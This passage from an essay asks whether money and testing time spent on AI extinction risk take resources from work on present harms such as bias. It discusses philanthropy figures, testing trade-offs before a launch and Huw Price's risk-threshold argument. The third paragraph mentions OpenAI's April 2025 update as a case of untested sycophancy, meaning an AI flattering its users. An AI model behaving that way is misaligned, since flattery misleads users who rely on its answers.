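The Future of Life Institute has received more than $600 million for work on existential risk from AI, according to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). That is about three times what the ten foundations jointly pledged for present harms in 2023. But researchers who study bias lost money only if the donors would otherwise have funded them, and donors who fear extinction might instead have funded work on pandemics or kept the money. Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of AI philanthropy in 2025 or 2026 that would show whether grants for present harms have fallen.

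Attention is most obviously scarce inside a company shortly before a launch. Suppose ten people have four weeks to test a model. If testing whether it helps people make biological weapons takes 30 of their 40 person-weeks, only ten are left for bias, fraud and everything else. Some methods also work much better against present harms than against future risks, or the reverse. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias and toxic language from training data, which may do little against existential risk on some accounts of where that risk comes from.

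Even here, cancelling the biological tests would help victims of bias only if managers kept the same people working on safety, rather than moving them to improve the model's programming skills. And over a year the limit is much looser, because a company that spends billions of dollars on computing can afford more testers. xAI, for instance, chose to have a tiny safety team in 2025. OpenAI's failure to test for sycophancy before its April 2025 update is a more plausible case of crowding out, since the company did test its most advanced models for severe harms. But Anthropic already had a sycophancy test by then, and a similar one would probably have taken OpenAI's team little time. AI companies don't publish how many people work on each kind of harm, so outsiders can't tell how often work on one takes staff from another.

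When staff time is scarce, moving some of it from work on bias to work on extinction risk is a mistake only if extinction risk deserves less of it. The philosopher Huw Price (2024) wrote *Big bang, low bar* in response to a Nature editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday. He accepts that time and money are finite, but argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and he suggests this as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from AI that could wipe out humanity. Many researchers estimate that the risk is far higher than that.

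Price's rule helps decide which risks deserve some attention, but a manager dividing up a testing team's week also needs to know what the work will achieve. An engineer who improves a filter for fake sexual images can expect it to protect somebody soon after launch. Nobody can yet say how much a week's work on controlling superintelligent AI lowers the chance of extinction.
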